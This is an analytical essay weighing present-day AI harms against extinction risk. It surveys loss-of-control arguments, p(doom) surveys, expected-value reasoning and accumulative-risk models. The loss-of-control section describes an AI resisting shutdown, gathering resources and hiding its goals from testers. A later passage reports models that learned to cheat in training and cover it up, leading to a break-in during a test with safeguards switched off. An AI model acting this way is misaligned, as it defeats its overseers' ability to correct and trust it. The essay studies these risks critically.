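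Müller and Spielkamp see influence working through people and money. They report that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. The funder has roots in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with the evidence available. It also paid for a fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI. That shows access, but the Senate's programme does not suggest that concern about extinction took over its agenda. Of the nine forums that Heinrich and his colleagues held in 2023, one dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. If AI had not seemed dangerous, a donor who aims to prevent extinction might have spent the money on pandemics rather than on biased hiring.

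The most recent evidence comes from news coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the summer's intrusions by AI agents produced few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and the predictions of extinction drew orders of magnitude more attention. So the intrusions, which had actually happened, got less attention than predictions. In Prospect, Philip Ball made a similar complaint, arguing that reporters treat people inside the industry as the experts and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

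But the intrusions came to light in July and the resignation followed in September, so the resignation cannot have kept the intrusions out of the news at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor give simpler reasons, that hacks are in the news every day and that this one caused no known harm to ordinary people. The resignation may even have brought the intrusions to new readers. Six days later, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) discussed both in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, urging readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The contrast in coverage shows that a prediction of everyone's death attracts more notice than a break-in at a software company, but not that either takes notice away from people whom a program has wrongly refused a loan.

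Present harms compete for attention with rivalry between states as well as with talk of extinction. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* describes an interview in which Gebru said that hypothetical future machines and rivalry between states push algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated corporate power into the background. To separate these influences, a researcher could use the resignation as a natural experiment. They could count each newspaper's stories about discrimination or wrongful arrests in the weeks before and after 8 September, and check whether the reporters who usually wrote them had moved to extinction, China or something else.

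## Should possible catastrophe come first?

Warnings of extinction may deserve any attention they draw away from present harms. That depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much weight people should give to a disaster of that size. Many who put catastrophe first think its size is almost enough reason to do so.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Misuse is the easier route to catastrophe to picture, because someone who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill, and a capable AI system could supply it. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* reports that Anthropic recently disclosed that military researchers had tried to create biological weapons with its AI.

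Loss of control takes more explaining. The worry is that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people running it and that they will be unable to stop it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the core of the argument, and an earlier essay of his, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), fills in the steps:

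1. People can build a machine that far outdoes them at the skills needed to take over the world, such as planning, hacking and persuasion.
2. They may manage this fairly soon.
3. Unless they take care to give the machine goals that serve human welfare, it may end up with very different ones.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so such a machine will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.
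5. People may then be unable to stop it, and may die because they are in its way.

A "goal" here is the outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about, as a chess program's moves tend towards checkmate, and it need not involve feelings. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine that makes as many paperclips as it can, out of whatever it can get. Philosophers use the name "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim in step 4. Häggström adds that such a machine would benefit from hiding its goals until it is strong enough, so its good behaviour in tests might prove little.

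The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the first step, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will eventually surpass humans. The record since 2019 supports Alexander, but he does not answer Pinker's point about experiments. A machine that designs a virus still needs time and a laboratory to find out whether it works.

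People who expect the second step to happen quickly often rely on an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor. Vold and Harris's *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) collects reasons why this might stall. Yoshua Bengio, now prominent for his warnings about AI, once speculated that problems grow complex so fast that they limit every kind of intelligence. David Chalmers pointed out that a system might lack the motive or the resources to improve itself. Vold and Harris say that a defender of the argument has to show that such obstacles are unlikely, or at least not certain. The weaker standard is easy to meet, but meeting it shows only that the chance of an intelligence explosion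 is above zero. Their own version of the argument concludes that people *can* build AI that threatens humanity's existence, which leaves open how likely they are to do so.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the third step, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know exactly what people consider wrong without that knowledge affecting its actions.

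The November essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, raises a more basic objection, that misalignment is an incoherent idea. It argues that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys instructions and hacks a website, and that nobody agrees on a single human will for it to match. But the argument above needs only a system that does something its operators would stop if they could. The essay's own account of the Hugging Face break-in shows how that can happen. The models had earned rewards in training for cheating that nobody detected, so they learned to cheat and cover it up, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The essay treats this as a reason for calm because the causes are ordinary, but the account also supports step 3, because the training strengthened what scored well and not what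 the trainers meant.

The last step of the argument, from AI to human extinction, is the vaguest. When challenged to say how AI would end humanity, Coxon suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media counts such events as crises that could kill people without ending civilisation. A common objection is that software without robots can do little physical harm. Häggström replies that it could persuade, pay or deceive people into acting for it. That explains how AI might cause physical harm, but not how it would kill everyone.

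### The argument from scale

For people who put catastrophe first, even a weak case of this kind may be enough, because of what is at stake. Häggström works through the sum for a single release of a new model. Suppose the chance that it kills everyone is one in a million. The expected number of deaths is then

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

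The sum grows enormously if it includes people not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which assumes a population of a billion, lives of a hundred years, and a planet that stays habitable for another billion years. The same one-in-a-million chance now gives

0.000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10,000,000,000

or 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive. Parfit supplied the moral idea behind this step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference lies between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger, because only the second one ends human history.

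Priorities depend on which of these sums is used. If only living people count, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves 8,000 expected lives. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so the money would do more good against malaria even at a much worse success rate. The chance of extinction would have to be about one in 13,000 for its expected toll to match a single year of malaria. If all 10¹⁶ people count, preventing extinction comes first even when the risk is one in a million.

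A more modest argument uses the scale of a possible disaster to decide what deserves study. Price's slogan for it is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts set a high bar for conviction because they most want to avoid punishing an innocent person. Price concludes that those who want to set aside the danger from AI bear the heavier burden of proof. They have to consider how likely they are to be wrong, and even a small chance of error is too much when everyone's life depends on it.

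Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the severity of a disaster is little evidence of its probability, and that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. The first point is true, but Price says only that a large disaster matters at a lower probability, not that its size makes it likely.

Both sides also appeal to the same precedent. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to the Newswire, they calculated that it could not and went ahead. Häggström points to the written report, which found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". That report is dated 1946, and the first test took place in July 1945. In both accounts, the low bar was right for deciding whether to investigate,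 and the physics then supplied the answer. AI has no equivalent of that physics, so a study may not end the argument.

Weak evidence of a catastrophic risk can justify studying it without justifying drastic measures. An emergency doctor orders a blood test on slight suspicion but needs stronger evidence to open the patient's chest. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, so a false alarm about AI could itself do lasting damage.

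### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

If people apply the low bar literally, it drops almost to zero for extinction. Suppose a government investigates any danger with an expected toll of at least one life. A bridge whose collapse would kill a hundred people qualifies if the chance of collapse is at least one in 100. Extinction qualifies at one in 8 billion, and people could claim that probability for almost any wild story.

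Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward obtained by magic. Pascal is nearly certain that the mugger is lying. But the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet, however small a probability Pascal gives to the promise.

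Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population raise the same difficulty. If humanity spreads to other galaxies or people come to live as software, Häggström notes, a chance of extinction as small as 10⁻³⁰ gives an expected toll in the trillions. He thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is probably greater than that, since the First World War began with a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo. Taking the calculation literally would therefore rule out even everyday acts like crossing a street.

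The obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show what that would cost in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Imagine a dying woman with a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9 per cent chance of working. That looks like a good trade. He then offers a hundred years, at 99.9 per cent of the previous chance, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and barely changes the odds. After 50,000 swaps she holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life, and its chance of working is

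0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

so she will almost certainly die at once.

If she accepts every swap, she is reckless, and the mugger can rob her too. If she stops somewhere, she turns down a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk, which also seems wrong. The only other option is to deny that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Beckstead and Thomas find none of these options comfortable. Häggström concludes that 8,000 expected deaths deserve serious weight, but he won't declare a release forbidden because of that calculation alone.

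Price replies that the puzzle hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. Häggström says that no reliable estimates exist, but still puts the present risk in double-digit percentages. A one-in-ten chance of death is far larger than the risks people insure their homes against. But a version of the puzzle still applies to anyone deciding where to give money, since one donor is very unlikely to be the person who prevents the disaster, even if the disaster is likely. One voter is also very unlikely to decide an election, and many people still vote. Because the mugger in the puzzle also offers a number, Price's reply works only if the experts' percentages mean something.

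### Do future people count, and can anyone help them?

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. If he is right, the 10¹⁶ people who might live later don't count towards the harm of extinction, because people who never exist are not made worse off.

John Broome found a difficulty in this neutrality. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If adding a person is neutral, having the child with either life is exactly as good as having none. The two lives should then be equally good, but we assumed that one is better. Defenders of neutrality can answer that having a child and having none are not comparable, but then they have to explain how anyone should choose between incomparable options.

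Häggström avoids the dispute. He has some sympathy for longtermism but has come to see it as an impractical detour. He thinks there is no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI may kill everyone alive today by 2030.

That reply removes the special place Parfit gave extinction, because if only living people matter, a disaster that kills everyone is barely worse than one that kills 99 per cent. The risk from AI must then be weighed in the same way as the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Living people also stand to gain from superintelligence if it cures their diseases, as Bostrom stresses in his 2026 model of when to launch it. The Breakthrough essay discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions, perhaps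 billions. The essay concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety and that governments should prepare for catastrophes people could actually bring about, a conclusion that someone who counts only living people has little reason to reject.

Another objection is that nobody can tell what the distant effects of an action will be. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. A hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known, and every act that affects who is born has such unforeseeable effects, which may be much larger than the foreseeable ones. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that we can often ignore these effects, because we have no more reason to expect them from sparing the woman than from killing her. She thinks the harder cases are those in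 which people have real arguments for opposite predictions and no way to weigh them against each other.

The long-run effects of slowing AI seem to be among the harder ones to predict. Slowing it might save humanity, or it might let a dictatorship take the lead and keep it for centuries. Longtermists answer that the effects of extinction are unusually predictable because extinction is permanent. Preventing it would certainly change the far future, though not necessarily for the better. The difficulty is smaller if we count only people alive today, since deaths in the next ten years are easier to predict than politics centuries from now.

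David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, and disputes the sums. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, he supposes that humanity faces the same chance *r* of extinction in every century and that each century it survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries ahead is then

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

If humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century, its expected future is nine centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to ten. The gain is one century whatever the level of risk, so people who think every century is very dangerous have no more reason to value safety work now than people who think the danger is slight.

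This reduces Bostrom's figure drastically. If the risk is 10 per cent in every later century, humanity can expect about ten more centuries if it survives this one, or 10 billion lives at his billion people per century. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them comes to 10,000 expected deaths, close to the 8,000 from counting only the living. To get back to something like 10¹⁶ lives, the risk must fall to around one in ten million per century and stay there. Many longtermists believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" after which the danger will fall sharply, perhaps because well-behaved AI will guard against it. Thorstad thinks the arguments for such a fall are weak. The claim that preventing extinction matters more than anything else therefore requires both a dangerous present and an extraordinarily safe future, and the evidence for the safe future is no better than the evidence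 for the dangerous present.

### What a p(doom) figure means

If we leave out the billions of people who might live in the future, the case for putting catastrophe first depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. Some probabilities come from counting past events. An insurer can give a driver a 5 per cent chance of a crash because it has counted crashes among similar drivers. Astronomers can even estimate the chance of an asteroid strike larger than any they have seen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises. Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid example in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They find nothing comparable for AI, since we can't use the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution to estimate how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

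That leaves a personal degree of belief. Betting is one way to give such a number meaning. Someone who believes an event is 10 per cent likely should think 10p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. But nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing forecasters, asks them to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans.

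Listeners often take an expert's p(doom) for a measurement. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares it to a financial adviser's statement that a portfolio has a 0.05 per cent chance of going bust. A client who later learned that the adviser had guessed would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton gave a figure of 10 to 20 per cent and told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". It puts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25 per cent and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

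A survey gives the median of many people's estimates instead of one person's feeling. For years the most quoted figure was 5 per cent, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, but it is now out of date. The group's next survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Alexander cited this survey of 1,580 researchers against the charge of a corporate plot. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts more recently, in May and June 2026. Their estimates, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depend on how fast AI advances by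 2030.

| Who answered | Outcome | By | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Normal Tech |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | Normal Tech |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 10% | Portfolio |
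| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The rows describe different disasters, so a reader cannot simply rank them. Changing the definition of catastrophe can move an estimate more than asking a different expert. An MIT study of 272 experts, published in June, found 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The wording of a question also affects the answers. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply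 than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless" and so tell us little about the world. The two Breakthrough writers also distrust mathematics that makes guesses about catastrophe look precise and empirical, and they want analysts to examine the actual paths to disaster instead. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is hard. An analyst needs a list of possible disasters before assigning probabilities to them, and for AI, nobody may have thought of many of them yet.

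Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are reliable. A forecaster who is perfect except that she rounds every chance below 1 per cent up to 1 per cent would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores that a perfect forecaster was better. In a preface to this year's reprint, Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they say they are not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead. Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They object that policymakers treat these figures like other forecasts, although no validated method produced them.

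The best defence comes from Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she answers the charge that worried people were more likely to reply by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that in 2023 the researchers who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5 per cent median as the rest. This suggests that activists did not skew the survey, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. Grace's main argument is that nobody can avoid guessing, because a government that rushes or regulates a technology is already betting on some view of its benefits and harms. The stated guesses of many informed people, she argues, are often better than the unstated guesses of a few. She asks readers to treat the figures as rough estimates and as a reason for urgent study. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond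 P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends ways of expressing uncertainty that do not require a probability.

Rough estimates of the chance of extinction can be good enough for a decision if they all fall on the same side of the one-in-13,000 benchmark from malaria. Estimates of 20 per cent, 2 per cent and even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are all above it, so the differences between them don't matter. The difference between 1 per cent and one in a million matters a great deal, because one in a million is below the benchmark, and no forecaster's record can settle which estimate is right. Low estimates also need careful reading, because some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If a government cited their optimism as a reason to skip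 those rules, it would undermine an assumption on which that optimism was based.

Smaller disasters may offer a partial test. Harford describes a new project, involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses from AI ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at under 5 per cent. The institute's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and if it does happen, they thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. People will be able to check that forecast, but whether the result is evidence about extinction depends on how extinction would happen. Attacks with AI tools come in every size, so a run of small ones would be some evidence of the risk of large ones. But if Häggström is right that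 a machine might hide its goals until it was strong enough to win, the years before a takeover could look much like years in which none was coming.

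## Can one approach cover both?

If small disasters can grow into large ones, people who worry about the harms AI does today and people who worry about extinction have more in common than their quarrel suggests. Some researchers want to treat the two concerns as parts of one problem, while others only want the two groups to back the same laws. Both projects start from doubts about the labels "near-term" and "long-term".

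### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use these labels for at least four different things:

- *Capabilities*: whether a problem comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems.
- *Impact*: whether the effects come soon or reach far into the future.
- *Certainty*: how well people understand the problem.
- *Extremity*: how large the harm could be.

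Each is a matter of degree. Four familiar problems come out differently on them.

| Problem | Capabilities | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the wrong man after a false face match | Today's | At once | High | Grave for him, small for society |
| Biased software keeps the same families poor for generations | Today's | Over many decades | Fairly low | Large |
| A small group uses AI to make a pathogen | Today's or somewhat better | Within months of release | Low | Up to millions of deaths |
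| A superintelligence escapes control | Far beyond today's | Within a decade, if Hubinger is right | Very low | Everyone |

Only the wrongful arrest fits the usual picture of a near-term problem in every respect. Lasting poverty needs no advance in AI, yet its effects could outlive everyone now working on it. The superintelligence counts as "long-term" because it needs better machines, but on Hubinger's view it could kill people before today's children grow up. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds that the labels can be insulting, since "near-term" can suggest short-sightedness and "long-term" can sound self-congratulatory.

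People within each of the two camps tend to give similar answers on several dimensions, but they still differ from one another. One person works on biased software because she thinks advanced AI is far off, while another does so because she thinks the worst off should be helped first. New evidence of rapid progress in AI should change only the first person's priorities.

The labels also lead people to attack positions nobody holds. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not imminent and so not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never said it was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start working on the danger then.

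Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on the lasting effects of AI not much more advanced than today's, because few others were studying them. The most ambitious attempt to combine the two concerns also starts from these effects.

### Collapse by accumulation

The philosopher Toby Ord has described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the risk of such an event decisive risk, meaning that something abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

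Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers the financial crisis of 2008 as a model. No bank intended to cause it. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages did little visible damage and regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the system could not withstand a shock it would once have absorbed.

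A hypothetical example shows how a shrinking safety margin can go unnoticed. Banks that can absorb a loss of £10 billion see this cushion shrink by £1 billion a year. Each year a shock costs them £4.5 billion, which they later recover. They survive for five years, but in the sixth the cushion is down to £4 billion and the same shock ruins them. Someone counting only failures would have judged the first five years equally safe.

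Kasirzadeh's account of AI runs in a similar way:

1. Different AI systems cause limited disruptions in different places, such as fraud, lost jobs or a flood of fake videos.
2. Each disruption spreads to whatever is closely connected, as distrust of news spreads to elections.
3. The disruptions make each other worse. A government that faces unrest increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
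4. Institutions become less able to correct mistakes, so new disruptions add to old ones.
5. A shock arrives, and the failures spread from one system to the next.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few people can tell real news from fake. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who trust no common source of information cannot cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The cyberattack weakens the illustration, because blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

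Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports only part of that reply. It showed that a shock can reach nearly every country within weeks, but most economies then recovered, helped by vaccines distributed through the same international links that had spread the virus. A collapse is existential only if it is permanent, and her story includes no reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

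*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a route that avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a collapse. Economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy. As AI takes over more of the work in all three, people could permanently lose their influence over society while everything still appears to function.

If damage can build up in this way, a society cannot wait for an accident to warn it. Vredenburgh notes that an accident might rally support for a ban on a technology that threatens a sudden catastrophe, but a weakening system can look sound until it is close to breaking. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that a single catastrophe is easier to picture and describe than gradual harm, which may therefore get less attention. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks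 began to rely on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a given shock. A health service could run a similar test by switching off a hospital's AI systems for a day, with staff standing by, to see whether doctors can manage without them. Kasirzadeh wants networks of regulators to watch for such weaknesses across sectors. She concedes that nobody yet has good methods for telling when a threshold is near, so for now her hypothesis is better treated as a reason to measure resilience than as a forecast.

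### Present AI as a risk factor

Present AI could also matter by making other disasters more likely or harder to handle. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "risk factor" for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the response to one, even if it is not a catastrophe itself. Ord's usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

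They trace several such routes from existing AI. Rivalry over AI can raise tension between nuclear-armed states and tempt developers to skimp on safety. Recommendation software that spreads false stories about vaccines can make the next pandemic deadlier. Surveillance can help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

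Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance this century of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people, and that false stories spread by software would raise the toll by a tenth. The expected cost is

0.2 × 10,000,000 = 2,000,000

deaths, with no need for a machine that has goals of its own. Someone who cares only about catastrophe then has a strong reason to fight misinformation now. The figures are made up, however, and leave out any lives that AI saves by speeding up the search for vaccines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately set such benefits aside, so they show that harmful routes exist, without showing that AI makes the world more dangerous on balance.

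These arguments also only partly connect the two concerns. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. False stories about vaccines plausibly weaken a society's defences, but a program that wrongly refuses one woman a loan probably does not, even though the lender still owes her redress.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also cooperate without settling how present harms and catastrophe are related. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people agree on what to do and leave aside why. This suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the preparatory discussions, reported that the participants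 agreed about the rights on condition that no one asked them why.

Stix and Maas think a divided field loses influence. In 2003 a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, helped reduce a complicated subject to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the treaty also depended on the American and Soviet governments wanting it.

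For AI, they propose cooperation on the publication of research that others could misuse, on military AI, on disinformation, and on hidden techniques for steering people's behaviour. A privacy campaigner and a longtermist could both vote to ban those techniques, the campaigner because companies use them to exploit their users, and the longtermist for fear that a government could use them to fix its own values in place for centuries.

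A joint statement in November 2025 put the idea into practice. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they jointly supported:

- disclosure of developers' safety measures, with regular independent audits;
- protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI systems;
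- government staff with the expertise to follow the industry;
- a rule that present AI systems must not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

Auditors inside a company can find both biased and dangerous programs, so audits are easy to agree on. The statement is also a test of one of Stix and Maas's worries, that such agreements may fail when the technology changes. Its writers all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029. Within a year of the statement, AI was solving major problems in mathematics, but none of the listed policies depended on that forecast.

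Preparing society to cope with shocks might also cover both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this resilience and gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning the response to cyberattacks, and teaching people to judge what they see online. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports preparation because disruption may come as a cascade of harms rather than as one distinct event, which fits Kasirzadeh's account. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", so people on both sides could end up agreeing on measures that do not work.

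Stix and Maas see a greater danger in vagueness, since everyone can sign a promise to develop AI responsibly without then having to do anything. They also regard agreements between the two sides as a stopgap, because a quick deal on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better one.

Some critics distrust any discussion of extinction risk. They mix two questions that people can answer separately: how likely and how bad the danger is, and how talking about it affects politics. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still think companies exploit the fear, and someone else may think the chance is negligible but see no harm in discussing it. Engineers and forecasters can help assess the danger, while evidence about lobbying and news coverage bears on the politics. Hospitals already keep ward falls and power failures on a single risk register and plan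 for each in proportion. A similar register for AI would not satisfy everyone, because choosing what goes on it is itself political, and a critic who thinks extinction is a fantasy may see its inclusion as a defeat.

Bristow and colleagues criticize dividing the AI debate into two sides because it leaves out open-source programmers, security specialists, and people in poorer countries whose main worry is being shut out of the technology. People also caricature each other more easily once they sort themselves into opposed groups. Bristow and colleagues recommend "surprising validators", people who say openly when the other side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor did this when they agreed with the *AI 2027* forecasters that alignment remains unsolved.

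### Where the two agendas conflict

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences are real disagreements. The conflicts are hardest to avoid where the same money, law or freedom is at stake.

Money is the simplest case. The evidence that talk of extinction has reduced support for work on present harms is weak, but budgets are still limited. Suppose a regulator can afford 100 inspectors, but needs 80 to check products for bias and another 80 to test models for dangerous abilities. Everyone may favour both programmes, but the regulator is 60 inspectors short. To decide which programme to cut, people would need the reasons they set aside in order to agree. A legislature with time for only one bill on AI faces the same problem.

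The two sides may want opposite laws on open models. A company that releases an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and alter it. Researchers can then look for bias without asking permission, and a small firm in Mozambique can adapt the model to a local language. But nobody can recall published weights, and a user can remove the safeguards before asking for help with a pathogen. Laws could allow open release only below some level of ability, but people who disagree about the odds of catastrophe will disagree about where to set that level. Giving outside researchers protected access to closed models would help them inspect the models, but it would not help the firm in Mozambique.

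Measures against catastrophe can also hurt people now. Suppose a government orders AI companies to scan private conversations for signs of bioterrorism. If 100 million people use chatbots and the scan wrongly flags one in 10,000, it puts 10,000 innocent people under suspicion. If police are quicker to suspect immigrants, immigrants will suffer most. Bristow and colleagues link concern about extinction to utilitarian values, which favour protecting the greatest number. They link concern about social harm to egalitarian or prioritarian values, which give more weight to the worst off. A utilitarian might accept the 10,000 mistakes to prevent one pandemic. An egalitarian might accept them only if they did not fall on people who already have the least protection.

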